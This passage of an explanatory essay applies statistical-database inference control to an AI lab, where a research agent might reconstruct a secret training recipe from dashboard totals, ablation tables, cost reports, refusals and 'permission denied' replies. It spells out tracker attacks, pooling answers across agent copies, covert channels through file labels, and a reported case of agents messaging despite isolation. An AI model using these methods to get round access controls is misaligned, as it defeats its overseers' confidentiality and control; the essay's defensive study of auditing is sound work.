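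Individual trackers take more searching, because the user must find a suitable way to split what he knows about the target. Schlörer found that ten or fewer characteristics singled out 98 of 100 randomly chosen medical records. Trying every way to split ten characteristics takes at most 1,024 queries, which would be tedious for a person at a terminal but quick for an agent that can write a script.

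The owner could raise k, but the dashboard would then answer fewer queries and might still reveal individual values. At k = 4 no general tracker exists, but Denning and colleagues showed that a user can instead use a *double tracker*, a pair of sets with one inside the other, as long as k is no more than n/3. At k = 5 the dashboard answers for only 28 of the 63 groups, yet the agent can still request the total for the five optimizer and architecture techniques from the main run (6.2), request it again with technique 8 added (9.9), and subtract to get technique 8's value of 3.7.

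The attack fails on this table only at k = 6. The dashboard then answers queries for just eight groups, each with exactly six members. Every one of these groups that includes technique 8 also includes techniques 3, 4 and 5, so its value stays hidden, but the data team loses nearly all use of the dashboard. Denning thought even k = n/4 was probably too strict for most statistical work, because it rules out half of all possible group sizes.

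### A number is not a recipe

The agent has now inferred that ALPINE has one optimizer change that acts after the main run and adds 3.7 points, more than any other technique in the table. It can't use a tracker to find out what the change is, because a tracker only recovers values stored in records, and the dashboard's records contain gains and categories but no description of how the techniques work.

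The value recovered in the laboratory is closer to a hint about where to look, whereas in a payroll database it is the secret itself. An agent that wanted to reinvent the recipe could start with late optimizer changes instead of experimenting across all six classes. How much that helps depends on how many plausible changes of this kind the public literature contains, which the agent cannot learn from the tracker.

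If ALPINE added a searchable field for each technique's learning rate, a tracker could recover that too, since it is a number in a record. The owner of such a dashboard should therefore treat every field as readable by anyone allowed to request totals, and leave out fields that describe the technique.

### Limiting the overlap between queries

All the tracker attacks compare groups that have most of their members in common. A system could therefore refuse any question whose group shares too many records with an earlier one. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, worked out how much protection this gives. In their model, the user picks records individually and every query returns the sum of exactly k of them, so k is now the size of every group. No two groups may share more than r records, and the user already knows l of the values. They proved that he needs at least

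1 + (k − (l + 1))/r

queries to learn a new value.

The proof works by counting the values that must cancel. The first query covers k values. To isolate one of them, the user must cancel every other value he doesn't already know, and a value can cancel only if it appears in at least two queries. If he already knows l values, at least k − (l + 1) values from the first query must appear again, and each later query can repeat at most r of them.

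Dobkin and colleagues also gave attacks that succeed, so the bound does not guarantee that the user will fail. When any two groups of k records may share at most one record and the user knows nothing in advance, 2k − 1 queries are enough if the database has at least k² − k + 1 records. For groups of three, that means five queries and at least seven records.

Suppose that the dashboard lets the agent pick any three techniques by number, but never two groups with more than one technique in common. The agent can ask for these five totals:

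| Techniques | Total gain |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.1 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 3.0 |
| 1, 4, 8 | 5.4 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 6.1 |
| 3, 6, 8 | 6.7 |

The last three totals add up to 18.2 and include technique 8 three times and each of techniques 1 to 6 once. Subtracting the first two totals removes techniques 1 to 6 and leaves 11.1, so the value for technique 8 is a third of that, or 3.7. The attack takes five queries, which is close to the lower bound of three for this case.

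Dobkin and colleagues also proved that some databases are too small for any such attack. With r = 1 and no prior knowledge, the user cannot succeed if n is less than k(k + 1)/2. For groups of five, this threshold is 5 × 6/2 = 15, so a database of twelve techniques is protected. But it is protected only because the dashboard can answer at most three questions. The first group uses five techniques, the second needs at least four new ones and the third at least three, which leaves none of the twelve for a fourth group that would need two more.

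In larger databases, limiting the overlap between groups does little to stop an attacker unless the owner also limits the number of queries. If groups have 100 records and any two may share up to ten, the lower bound on the number of queries needed to recover a value is only eleven. Adam and Wortmann (1989), in *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases*, concluded that for typical values the bound does not hinder attackers in practice. They also noted that several users could cooperate to get around the overlap limit, and that the limit would prevent the system from releasing totals for both a group and part of it, such as all patients and all patients on a certain treatment. Denning and Schlörer (1983), in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, wrote that the limit had "no practical interest" because it withheld so much.

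Research agents make cooperation easier. Ten copies of an agent can each ask a few questions and pool the answers in a shared file, so a query limit for each copy would not help. The laboratory would have to count all copies as one user. If the agent already knows the gains of some techniques from published papers, l is also higher and the minimum number of queries falls.

Denning thought that in practice a database might be safe from attacks that use carefully composed groups, especially if a person had to formulate and pose the queries without a computer. An AI agent can do both automatically. To counter these attacks, researchers developed query auditing, in which the system checks what all the answers so far reveal in combination, rather than how much any two groups overlap.

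### Exact answers

The dashboard is easy to attack because it adds up stored numbers, but most of what an agent reads in a laboratory is less orderly. Whether subtraction still works there depends on whether the answers are exact, the data stay fixed between queries, and the quantities are additive.

Two real training runs with the same settings can get different benchmark scores because of random choices during training. If this variation has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of about 0.7. A technique worth 3.7 points would still stand out clearly, but one worth 0.4 would not.

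The agent could repeat both runs and average the results. With fifty runs of each kind, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.1, which is small enough to detect a gain of 0.4. The agent may have enough compute for fifty small runs, but not for fifty full training runs. If a dashboard added fresh random noise to each answer, the agent could average it away more easily, because repeating a query takes almost no compute.

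Rounding gives some protection, but Denning and Schlörer warn that trackers can sometimes defeat it. *Optimal Disclosure Limitation Strategy in Statistical Databases* derives conditions under which refusing some queries and adding noise to the rest stops trackers better than either measure alone. Enough noisy answers can still reveal the records.

### Fixed data

Denning and colleagues assume that nobody changes the database during an attack. If ALPINE adds a thirteenth technique between the agent's two queries, the difference between the answers may include the new technique's gain as well as the target's. An agent that does not notice the change will get a wrong value.

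A change in the database between two queries can also reveal a hidden value. Suppose the main-run total is 8.5 on Monday and 10.2 on Tuesday, and the count has gone from seven to eight. The agent learns, without any padding, that the new technique adds 1.7 points. Both groups are within the permitted sizes, so a control that checks only group size would allow both queries. Adam and Wortmann warn that frequent new versions of a database let users exploit the differences in ways that are hard to foresee.

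Denning and Schlörer thought that owners could probably ignore such changes if the people asking for statistics could not update the database. A research agent may not meet that condition. If it can switch a component on or off and rerun an experiment, it can create the before-and-after pair it needs. Even if the component is a sealed program whose code the agent cannot read, the difference between the two scores shows what the component contributes.

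### Quantities that add up

Trackers work only if a group's total equals the sum of its members' values. The dashboard guarantees this because it adds stored gains, but techniques in a real model affect one another. Suppose techniques 3 and 8 fix the same training instability. Technique 8 might add 3.7 points to a model without technique 3 but only 1.5 to a model with it.

If the dashboard reported the measured score of a model trained with each group, subtraction would give the contribution of technique 8 to one particular combination. Trackers with different padding would recover different values instead of one fixed value, though these may still be useful to the agent.

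Dobkin and colleagues showed that a user can also extract single values from medians, so replacing sums with another statistic does not necessarily make a system safe. If two groups share only one technique, no two techniques have the same gain, and both groups have the same median, then that median is the shared technique's gain.

### Where an agent could use subtraction

These premises imply that ablation tables are among the most exposed laboratory documents, although this prediction does not rest on any measurement of working agents. An ablation table gives the score of a complete system and then its score with each component removed in turn. Each row with a missing component is an "all but one" group, which the dashboard's upper size limit blocks. With one subtraction per component, the agent can work out how much each one contributes to that system. The result is as reliable as the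 runs behind it, but because components interact, the same component may contribute a different amount in another system.

Cost reports fit the premises even better, because chip-hours add up exactly and the figures stay fixed once the month has closed. If a laboratory used 10.0 million chip-hours and its open projects account for 8.8 million, the secret projects used 1.2 million. If only one secret project was running, the agent knows exactly how many chip-hours that project used. As with the dashboard, the agent learns a figure about the work but doesn't learn the method.

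Comparing two versions of a code file can reveal more than a number, because it shows which lines changed, and those lines may contain part of the technique. An agent that is allowed to read the later version already has access to those lines, so this is partly direct disclosure, but the comparison also shows which twenty lines among thousands were added on the day ALPINE's recipe went into use. A laboratory that removes a secret from the current version also has to remove it from the history, or the agent can find it by comparing versions.

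Subtraction fails when gains are small and measured in a few noisy runs, and it recovers almost nothing from prose. If one summary describes ten techniques and another describes nine of them, removing the shared words does not leave a description of the tenth. The sanitized summary that SUMMIT received contains numbers, but they all describe the whole recipe, so the agent has no figure for the recipe without technique 8 to subtract.

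## Auditing the record of past queries

An auditor is a program that logs every query a user makes and checks each new one against the log. It refuses a query if the answer, combined with earlier answers, would expose a single hidden value. On ALPINE's dashboard, it would answer the first two queries of the general tracker attack and refuse the third, because subtracting the first answer from the third would reveal technique 8's gain. Users still get exact answers to the queries it allows, which Adam and Wortmann count among its advantages.

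Shmatikov's lecture slides *Query Auditing* distinguish online auditing, which checks a query before it is answered, from offline auditing, which searches a log of answered queries for leaks that have already happened.

### Answers as equations

Let x₁ to xₙ be the hidden values, such as the gains of n techniques. The total for a group gives the user an equation:

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ = d

Here d is the answer, and aᵢ is 1 if record i belongs to the group and 0 if it doesn't. The user can add such equations, subtract them and multiply them by any number. The user learns xᵢ if some combination leaves xᵢ as the only unknown.

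Each query can be written as a row of coefficients (a₁, …, aₙ). The *span* of the answered queries is the set of all rows the user can build by scaling and adding them. The *unit vector* of record i has a 1 in position i and zeros everywhere else. The user can deduce xᵢ from the answers if and only if the span contains this unit vector.

The word "exactly" is correct only if the values can be any real numbers. Then, if the unit vector lies outside the span, xᵢ and some other values can always be changed together without changing any answer. For example, if the user knows only that x₁ + x₂ = 2.0, x₁ could be higher by any amount and x₂ lower by the same amount.

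Chin and Ozsoyoglu (1982), in *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases*, turned this test into a method called Audit Expert. It stores the answered queries as a matrix and keeps simplifying the rows, so that an exposed value shows up as a row with a single nonzero entry. Suppose that the agent in SUMMIT can pick techniques by number and asks for four totals, in a pattern that Adam and Wortmann use as an example:

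| Query | Techniques | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3, 4 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 8 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 2, 4, 8 | 5.0 |

The first two queries have no techniques in common, so the auditor answers them and stores their rows unchanged. Subtracting both from the third leaves x₈ − x₂ − x₄. The auditor reverses the signs of this row and uses it to remove x₂ from the first row. The matrix is now:

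| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₈ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Every row has at least two nonzero entries, so the auditor answers the third query. For the fourth, it subtracts row 3 from x₂ + x₄ + x₈ and gets 2x₈. An agent with all four answers could do the same with the totals and find that 2x₈ is 7.4, so the auditor refuses to answer it. It decides this from the membership of the groups, without looking at any gain.

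The auditor also has to recheck the old rows, because a new query can expose a value there. For instance, someone who already has the total for techniques 1, 2 and 3 can subtract the total for 2 and 3 to get the value for technique 1.

With n records, the matrix has at most n rows of n entries. The time for each new query therefore grows no faster than n², and the time for m queries no faster than mn². In 1989 Adam and Wortmann considered the method suitable only for small databases. For 10,000 records, n² is 100 million, and an ordinary computer today can do that many operations in well under a second, while a table of twelve techniques takes almost no time.

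The order in which queries arrive determines which one the auditor refuses. Any three of the four are safe together, so an agent that starts with query 4 gets an answer to it and is refused a later query instead. An auditor that handles queries as they arrive may therefore answer trivial questions and then refuse an important one. Chin and Ozsoyoglu showed that choosing refusals to release as much as possible is *NP-complete*. No known method solves an NP-complete problem quickly in every case, and a fast method for one such problem would give a fast method for all of them.

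Audit Expert can refuse queries that are safe to answer, because it was designed for users who know exactly which records are in each group. Adam and Wortmann note that users of real databases rarely know this, though an agent that picks techniques by number does. Audit Expert can also let individual values be disclosed, because it allows totals for groups of two. If the agent knows from a published paper that technique 4 adds 0.5 points, it can work out from query 2 that technique 3 adds 2.1. The owner can prevent this by entering the values the agent already knows in the matrix as if they were answered queries, but must first find out which values those are.

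### Yes-or-no secrets

Audit Expert can also miss a leak when the hidden values have limits. Suppose that ALPINE keeps a second table, which records whether the recipe uses each of four published techniques, A to D. This table is much closer to the recipe itself than a list of gains. The agent may ask how many techniques in a group the recipe uses, and it gets three answers, adapted here from Shmatikov's slides:

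- Of A, B and D, the recipe uses one.
- Of B and C, it uses one.
- Of A and C, it uses one.

The last two answers imply that the recipe uses both A and B or neither. If it used both, the first answer would be at least two. It therefore uses neither, so it must use C and D. The agent now knows the whole table, yet Audit Expert would classify all three queries as safe, because its equations would also hold if A and B were each 0.3, C were 0.7 and D were 0.4.

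When values are yes or no, a single answer can reveal every value in a group. If the agent asks how many of A and B the recipe uses and the answer is two, it learns that the recipe uses both. An auditor that checked only which groups were queried would have to refuse every query, so it must also consider the actual answers, but then its refusals may reveal information.

Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan (2000), in *Auditing Boolean Attributes*, proved that deciding whether a set of sums exposes a yes-or-no value is *coNP-complete*, which means that no fast general method exists unless every NP-complete problem has one. Jonsson and Krokhin (2008), in *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases*, give a short argument for a close variant, in which the auditor checks one chosen value. They start from an NP-complete logic puzzle with many overlapping conditions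 of the form "exactly one of these three statements is true". Each condition can be written as a sum that equals 1. They then add a yes-or-no value that appears in none of the conditions. If the puzzle has a solution, the extra value can be either yes or no, so the sums do not expose it. If the puzzle has no solution, the extra value has no possible setting, which counts as exposed under their definition. A fast method for checking exposure would therefore also quickly determine whether the puzzle has a solution.

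A real database always produces a solvable puzzle, because the stored values satisfy every answer. The problem is still hard. One can add a switch to any puzzle so that it has one known solution with the switch on, and a solution with the switch off only if the original puzzle has one. To find out whether the answers reveal the switch's setting, the auditor has to determine whether the original puzzle has a solution.

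### Limits and intervals

Limits on hidden values matter for numbers as well as for yes-or-no values. Li, Wang and colleagues give an example in *Auditing Interval-Based Inference* where product models A and C together sold 200 units, and A and B together sold 4,200. Neither answer exposes an exact figure. But sales can't be negative, so A sold at most 200 units and B sold between 4,000 and 4,200. The width of B's interval is less than 5 percent of its true sales, which an owner might well regard as a leak. The cost reports of an AI laboratory have the same weakness, because no project can use a negative number of chip-hours.

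To catch such leaks, an auditor can calculate the lowest and highest possible value of each record, given all the answers and limits. If the values are real numbers, the auditor can use linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value that a set of linear conditions allows. With the algorithm that Li and colleagues consider, the time grows as mn to the power 5.5 instead of mn². If the values are whole numbers with limits, the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

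Jonsson and Krokhin worked out which kinds of query an auditor can check quickly when each hidden value comes from a finite list:

| What the answers report about a group | Checking for an exposed value |
|---|---|
| The largest value | Fast |
| The smallest value | Fast |
| The largest for some groups, the smallest for others | coNP-complete |
| The sum or the ordinary average | coNP-complete |
| The remainder when the sum is divided by the number of possible values | Fast |
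| The median | coNP-complete |

Jonsson and Krokhin try each possible value of one record and check whether the other records can still be consistent with all the answers. If only one value works, the answers expose the record. The audit is therefore fast whenever this consistency check is fast. Their proof that all other kinds of query are coNP-complete relied on a conjecture about such consistency problems, which Andrei Bulatov and Dmitriy Zhuk each proved in 2017.

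Largest-value queries are easy to audit because each answer sets an upper limit for every record in the group, and at least one record must equal it. They can still leak individual values. For example, if the largest gain among techniques 3 and 5 is 2.1, and the largest among techniques 3 and 8 is 3.7, then technique 3 gained at most 2.1, so technique 8 must have gained 3.7.

An owner may also want to stop users from narrowing a value to a short list. Jonsson and Krokhin proved that, for some kinds of query, an auditor can quickly tell whether the answers leave only one possible value, but not whether they leave two or fewer.

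### What the hardness results leave possible

For arbitrary sums over yes-or-no values, these results show that no auditor can be both always correct and always fast, unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution. They describe the worst cases as tables grow. A table of twelve yes-or-no entries has only 4,096 possible settings, which a computer can check almost instantly. For larger tables, Li and colleagues point to standard search methods for whole-number problems, which often finish in practice but are not guaranteed to.

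The owner can also restrict the queries. Kleinberg and colleagues found a fast, exact method for one-dimensional ranges, where each query covers neighboring records in a fixed order, such as all training runs between two dates. Each answer gives the difference between two running totals, one up to the start of the range and one up to its end, and fast methods exist for equations of that form. If users can set ranges in two fields at once, such as date and model size, the problem is NP-hard again.

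A third possibility is a cautious auditor, which never allows an unsafe query but sometimes refuses a safe one. Kleinberg and colleagues proposed one for yes-or-no values. For each record, it looks for another record that has the opposite value and belongs to exactly the same queried groups. Swapping the two values would not change any answer, so no user can tell which record has the yes. If every record has such a match, the auditor can safely answer all the queries, and it can check this quickly even in a large table.

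The cautious auditor sometimes refuses unnecessarily. Suppose the agent learns that the recipe uses exactly one of A and B, and exactly one of B and C. The recipe could use A and C but not B, or only B, so the agent can't tell whether any particular technique is used. The cautious auditor would still refuse, because no two of these techniques belong to exactly the same groups.

Auditing is hard because the auditor has to handle every set of queries that users might submit. An attacker needs only one set that he knows how to solve, and the agent that asked about A, B, C and D solved its set in a few lines of reasoning. A laboratory therefore should not treat the difficulty of auditing as evidence that a secret is safe.

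### Many copies of one agent

Adam and Wortmann doubted that auditing would work in real systems, partly because an auditor cannot account for users who cooperate. Suppose two copies of the agent in SUMMIT split the four queries about gains, so that one asks queries 1 and 3 and the other asks 2 and 4. If the auditor keeps a separate history for each copy, it answers all four, because neither pair exposes anything. Once both copies write their answers to a shared file, either can calculate technique 8's gain.

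Research agents pool answers like this as part of their normal work. One agent leaves notes for the next, and a person who combines several agents' reports also combines their answers. Telling agents to work separately may not prevent this, since METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had exchanged messages despite their supposed isolation.

The laboratory could instead keep one history for all copies. The copies would then gain nothing by pooling their answers, but they would share a limited supply. Twelve independent equations determine twelve unknowns, so the auditor can release at most eleven independent totals about twelve techniques. After that, it can give only answers that the agents could already calculate from earlier ones. Eleven agents with one question each could use up the supply, and the auditor might then refuse a twelfth agent's first question.

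The supply grows with the number of records. A table with a million rows could in principle allow almost a million independent totals, and *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing*, a 2006 paper, found that an auditor for sums would rarely have to refuse queries on large databases. A shared history is much more restrictive when many users ask about few records, as at ALPINE. Mint's figure for Anthropic's most-used internal platform is about 30,000 agents running at once. If each asked one independent question about the same table, they would use up the supply for any table with 30,000 records or fewer.

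An auditor might be able to keep shorter query histories for agents than for people, because a laboratory can erase an agent's working memory but not a person's. If the laboratory deletes everything a copy learned once its task is finished, the auditor could start the next copy with an empty history. However, the laboratory runs the agent to get its report, and later readers can still see any total in it.

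Another way to deal with collusion is to decide in advance which totals to release and give them to everyone. *Towards a Practical Auditing Method for the Prevention of Statistical Database Compromise* reports that Audit Expert needs much less time and storage in this static mode, so large databases can use it too. Adam and Wortmann describe a simple version called partitioning. The owner divides the records into separate groups, none of which has only one member, and releases totals only for whole groups. ALPINE could put technique 8 with the two later architecture changes and publish these totals:

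| Group | Techniques | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer, main run | 1, 2 | 2.0 |
| Architecture, main run | 3, 4, 5 | 4.2 |
| Data, main run | 6, 7 | 2.3 |
| Optimizer or architecture, afterwards | 8, 9, 10 | 5.0 |
| Data, afterwards | 11, 12 | 1.5 |

Copies that pool these figures cannot calculate any single gain from them, however many copies there are, because a group's total stays the same if one member's gain rises and another's falls by the same amount. An agent that already knows the gains of techniques 9 and 10 could still work out technique 8's gain. The data team also no longer sees that the largest gain came from late optimizer changes. Schlörer examined many practical databases and found that a considerable number of groups had only one member, and that merging them with larger groups lost a lot of information.

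For small numerical tables that many agents consult, fixed totals are probably the better choice. The owner can check them once, and one agent's questions don't limit the answers another can get. An online auditor makes more sense for large tables, where the laboratory cannot predict what agents will need to ask.

### Logging everything an agent reads

Database auditors saw only the queries that users sent to one system, not what users had read on paper or heard from colleagues. A laboratory can keep a more complete record for an agent, because files, search results and messages all reach the agent through software that can log them. If the software logs every input, the record covers everything the agent has read during its task. An unrecorded channel between agents would leave a gap, and the record also omits whatever the model learned in training.

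Such a log makes offline auditing more useful. In *Auditing SQL Queries*, Motwani, Nabar and Thomas (2008) studied how to check a batch of answered queries for leaks of confidential data. They compared several definitions of a suspicious batch. Some detect more leaks, while others are easier to check. A laboratory could run similar checks on its agents' logs overnight, when a slow search would not delay anyone's work. The laboratory would find some leaks too late to prevent them, but it could still keep the affected agent's notes from other agents.

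The log does not show what the agent can infer from its reading. Audit Expert requires a list of the hidden values and an equation for what each answer implies about them. Suppose the agent reads this note in SUMMIT: "Since the new schedule, duplicated code files no longer hurt late in training." The note mentions no technique or gain. A reader who knows the research literature might still take it as evidence for a particular way of lowering the learning rate, while another reader might learn nothing from it. There is no agreed equation for what the note reveals, so an auditor can't enter it in its matrix.

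Even with databases, equations did not capture everything that users could infer. Lipton and Wong (1984) pointed out that most research on inference had looked at statistical totals, although experts may notice patterns in the data that the owner does not know about, and other users can draw conclusions from common knowledge. In 1981, Chin and Ozsoyoglu had proposed a more ambitious design that would keep an up-to-date record of what each group of users knew, including knowledge from outside the database. Adam and Wortmann knew of no complete working version in 1989. Such a record would be even harder to keep for an agent whose model has learned much of the published research.

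A complete log lets the laboratory narrow the comparison between copies with and without access to SUMMIT. Staff could give some copies only the files listed in one agent's log, to test what those files reveal about the recipe. If these copies fail to reconstruct it, the files may still contain an inference channel, because a stronger model or a few more experiments might have succeeded. Audit Expert's finding that a set of totals is safe applies to every possible way of combining them, but a failed reconstruction covers only the attempts the copies made.

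## What refusals and false answers reveal

A user can sometimes work out a hidden value from an auditor's refusal to answer. Suppose a database holds three hidden numbers, a, b and c. The user asks for the largest of the three and gets 9. He then asks for the larger of a and b, and the auditor refuses. If a or b were 9, the auditor would have answered 9, because that answer wouldn't reveal any single number. The user can conclude that a and b are both below 9, so c is 9.

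Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005) pointed out in *Simulatable auditing* that a method for finding leaks in a log of answered queries is not safe for deciding which new queries to answer. The method may correctly identify what the answers reveal, but it ignores what the user learns from the refusals. *Simulatable Auditing in Micro-Databases* (Deng, 2010) explains that refusals leak information because the auditor bases its decisions on hidden values.

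One refusal can expose several values. In an example from Shmatikov's slides, the user learns that a, b and c add up to 15, and the auditor then refuses to give the largest. If the largest were above 5, many combinations would fit and the auditor would have answered. It cannot be below 5, because the sum would then be less than 15. The user can therefore infer that all three numbers are 5, just as they could have from an answer.

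An auditor can also go wrong by ignoring its own earlier refusals. Suppose that each number lies between 0 and 100, and that the owner considers a number exposed once the user can place it within a range one unit wide. The user asks for a + b and the auditor refuses. It refuses only if the sum is at most 1 or at least 199, so the user learns that a and b are either both between 0 and 1 or both between 99 and 100. The user then asks for b + c. The auditor checks only its earlier answers, and there are none, so it replies that the sum is 50. This means b cannot be 99 or more, so the user knows that a and b are between 0 and 1 and that c is between 49 and 50.

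### Refusing without looking at the secret

Kenthapadi and colleagues proposed *simulatable auditing* as a remedy. An auditor is simulatable if someone who sees only the new query and the earlier queries and answers can always predict whether the auditor will refuse. The user already has this information, so a refusal reveals nothing new. The auditor reads the hidden values to calculate an answer only after it has decided to give one.

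The auditor considers every set of values that fits the earlier answers and refuses if the new answer would expose a value in even one of those sets. In the first example, it always refuses to give the larger of a and b, because c might be the only 9. The user therefore cannot tell from the refusal whether c is the only 9.

Making the auditor simulatable means it also withholds harmless answers, and how many depends on the kind of query. Sums require no extra refusals if the values can be any real numbers, because Audit Expert uses only the list of which records are in each group and is therefore already simulatable.

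A simulatable auditor withholds more harmless answers when queries ask for the largest value. Suppose ALPINE's dashboard has revealed that the largest gain among all twelve techniques is 3.7, and the agent in SUMMIT next asks for the largest gain in a group of eleven. An ordinary auditor would refuse only if the group left out technique 8, so its refusal would reveal that technique 8 has the gain of 3.7. A simulatable auditor refuses for all twelve possible groups, which withholds eleven harmless answers to protect one value. It would still answer if the agent asked about a group of two to ten techniques.

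When the secrets are yes-or-no values, the auditor has to refuse every count. Any count might expose a whole group, so the auditor must refuse the agent's first question whatever the true answer is. It then has no earlier answer that could rule out exposure by the next count, so it must refuse that one too. An owner who wants to release such counts has to accept some risk of exposure.

*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposes instead that the auditor work out what each refusal reveals and account for it in later decisions. That would have stopped the leak through b + c. In the first example, the auditor would have to do this calculation before refusing, because the refusal alone exposes c.

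### Refusing and lying

*Answering Queries Without Revealing Secrets* (Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet, 1983) had studied the problem two decades earlier, in systems that answer questions by logical deduction and sometimes refuse. It identifies which rules for refusing are safe if the user knows nothing about what the system keeps secret, and proves that one rule is safe even if the user does know.

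Later work developed this into *controlled query evaluation*. A program called a censor keeps a list of secrets and a record of what the user already knows, and distorts an answer when the true one would reveal a secret. *Selected Results and Related Issues of Confidentiality-Preserving Controlled Interaction Execution* (Biskup, 2016) illustrates this with the health record of Lisa, who has a broken arm and a broken leg. The user knows that a broken arm means a light workload and that a broken leg means high costs. The secret is that Lisa has both.

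The user asks about the arm, and the censor truthfully confirms that it is broken, because a light workload alone is not secret. When the user then asks about the leg, the censor refuses to answer because a yes would complete the secret. If it refused only when the leg was broken, the refusal would reveal that the leg was broken. Under Biskup's rule, the censor therefore checks both possible answers and refuses if either would reveal a secret, so it would refuse even if the leg were healthy.

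The censor could instead lie and say that the leg is not broken. But a lie has to be consistent with the censor's other answers. Suppose ALPINE's list of secrets contains two statements, "the recipe uses technique A" and "the recipe uses technique B". Only the first is true, but the agent should not be able to conclude either. The agent asks whether the recipe uses at least one of them. A yes proves neither statement, so the censor tells the truth. The agent then asks about A. A yes reveals the first secret, while a no, combined with the earlier answer, implies the second. *Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases* (Biskup and Weibert, 2005) calls this a "hopeless situation", because every available answer is harmful.

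A censor that only lies must therefore also protect the disjunction of its secrets, here "the recipe uses A or B", although that statement is not on the list. It has to lie in reply to the first question. A censor that only refuses can answer that question truthfully:

| The agent asks whether the recipe uses | Truth | Censor that refuses | Censor that lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | Yes | Yes | No |
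| A | Yes | Refuses | No |
| B | No | Refuses | No |

The disjunction becomes harder to protect as the list grows. If ALPINE lists every optimizer the recipe could use, the agent already knows that one of the statements is true, because every recipe needs an optimizer. Biskup's rule for lying would then make the censor answer every question falsely, and an agent that knew the rule could reverse the answers.

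The same difficulty arises with a single fact if the owner wants to hide whether it is true. Biskup and Bonatti's *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation* distinguishes potential secrets, which the system hides only if they are true, from secrecies, for which the user may learn neither the fact nor its opposite. To protect a secrecy about A, the list would have to contain both "uses A" and "does not use A". One of these is always true, so lying alone cannot work if the user knows the list.

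A combined censor lies when only the true answer would reveal a secret, and refuses when both the true and false answers would. It can truthfully say that the recipe uses A or B and then refuse to say whether it uses A. It does not need to hide the fact that the recipe uses one or the other, and it can give more useful answers than a censor that can only lie or only refuse.

Whether refusal alone or lying alone works better depends on the policy and on what the user knows about it. When the user does not know the secrecies, refusal can give more useful answers while protecting the same secrets. When the user knows the potential secrets, *Lying versus refusal for known potential secrets* (Biskup and Bonatti, 2001) found that neither method is better in general, and that under fairly natural assumptions both give the user the same information. A user who knows how the lying censor works knows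 that it would deny the broken leg whether or not Lisa had one, so he learns nothing from the denial and can treat it as a refusal.

All three methods are proven to guarantee that, whatever the user asks, some other set of facts fits his prior knowledge, would have produced the same answers, and makes the secret false. That other set only has to be possible, so an agent that is 99 percent sure the recipe uses A still counts as not knowing it. Pappachan's *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* uses a stricter standard called full deniability, under which the answers may not reveal anything about the sensitive data.

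### Two versions of one record

In a multilevel secure (MLS) database, a refusal to store something can also reveal a secret. A table normally has a key, a column in which no two rows may have the same value. The lecture slides *Multilevel Security (MLS)* describe an uncleared user who tries to add a row that places something called Wombat in Norfolk. A Secret row that he cannot see already places Wombat in the Persian Gulf. If the database rejects his row because the name is taken, he learns that a hidden row exists. If it deletes the Secret row instead, an uncleared user has destroyed secret data. *Polyinstantiation* means keeping both rows, with the same key but different labels.

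The conflict can also start with the user who has the higher clearance. If the Norfolk row already exists, a Secret user who wants to record the Persian Gulf instead cannot overwrite it without changing what uncleared users see. If the database refuses his entry, he cannot record the truth. So the database again keeps both versions.

The lower row can then serve as a *cover story*, a false entry that hides the existence of the true one. Blank fields do not hide it. In the slides' table of starships, anyone can see that Enterprise is exploring and is bound for Talos. An uncleared user sees only Voyager's name, because its objective (spying) and destination (Mars) are Secret, but he can infer from the blanks that its mission is secret. The owner could fill the blanks with "exploration" and "Talos" instead.

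Cover stories make the database harder to use for people who are cleared to know the truth. Someone with a Secret clearance sees two rows for Wombat. He cannot tell from the rows alone whether the lower-classified one is a deliberate cover story, an old position, an honest mistake or a different Wombat. A count of the rows includes Wombat twice. If another table refers to Wombat, the database needs a rule for choosing between the two rows. If an uncleared clerk changes Norfolk to Boston, someone has to check whether the Secret row is still correct.

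The versions can also multiply if the database labels each entry separately and allows every combination. Two objectives and two destinations then produce four rows for Voyager. One is true, one is the cover story, and the other two are neither. The 1996 survey by Ashby and colleagues belonged to a series with one volume on polyinstantiation and another on the integrity of keys and of references between tables.

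### What an agent learns from files it cannot open

Ashby and colleagues list the existence or absence of data as something users can draw inferences from, along with data that disappears when its owner raises the label. An agent can observe both in an ordinary file system. Suppose the agent in SUMMIT takes fifty published techniques and tries to open a file named after each one in ALPINE's folder. Three attempts return "permission denied" and 47 return "no such file". The agent has read none of the files' contents, but it now has good evidence that ALPINE works on those three techniques. This tells it more about the recipe than the dashboard's totals could.

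Visible codewords and gaps are weaker hints. The word ALPINE means nothing by itself, but if it appears in the settings of a shared program, the agent learns where the laboratory uses the recipe. If the logs in SUMMIT cover runs 209 to 215 but omit 212, the agent can guess that run 212 was special. Moving a revealing schedule from SUMMIT into ALPINE can give the agent the same kind of hint if it saw the file listed in SUMMIT the day before.

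A search tool can leak more than a list of files. According to the slides on multilevel security, a query can reveal something about a hidden column Y even if it displays only a permitted column X. If a user asks for all X where Y has a certain value, any result tells the user something about Y. In the same way, if a search tool scans ALPINE's files and reports "three hidden results" for a technique's name, the user learns that the files contain that name.

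Two parties can also use refusals to send messages. In the slides' example, a program working at a low level creates a dummy file, and a cleared accomplice either raises the file's label or leaves it alone. The low-level program then tries to read the file and learns one bit from whether it succeeds. With twelve such files, an agent in ALPINE could tell an agent in SUMMIT which of twelve techniques the recipe uses.

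A simulatable access rule would base each decision on the agent's role, what it has already read and the path it requests, and never on what a protected file contains or whether it exists. In the simplest version, the agent may open anything in SUMMIT's folder and gets the same reply, "not available", after the same delay, for every path outside it. The agent can predict all fifty replies before it asks, so it learns nothing from them. Searches would cover only files that the agent may open. Staff in ALPINE also could not change the labels of files in SUMMIT, which would close the channel through dummy files.

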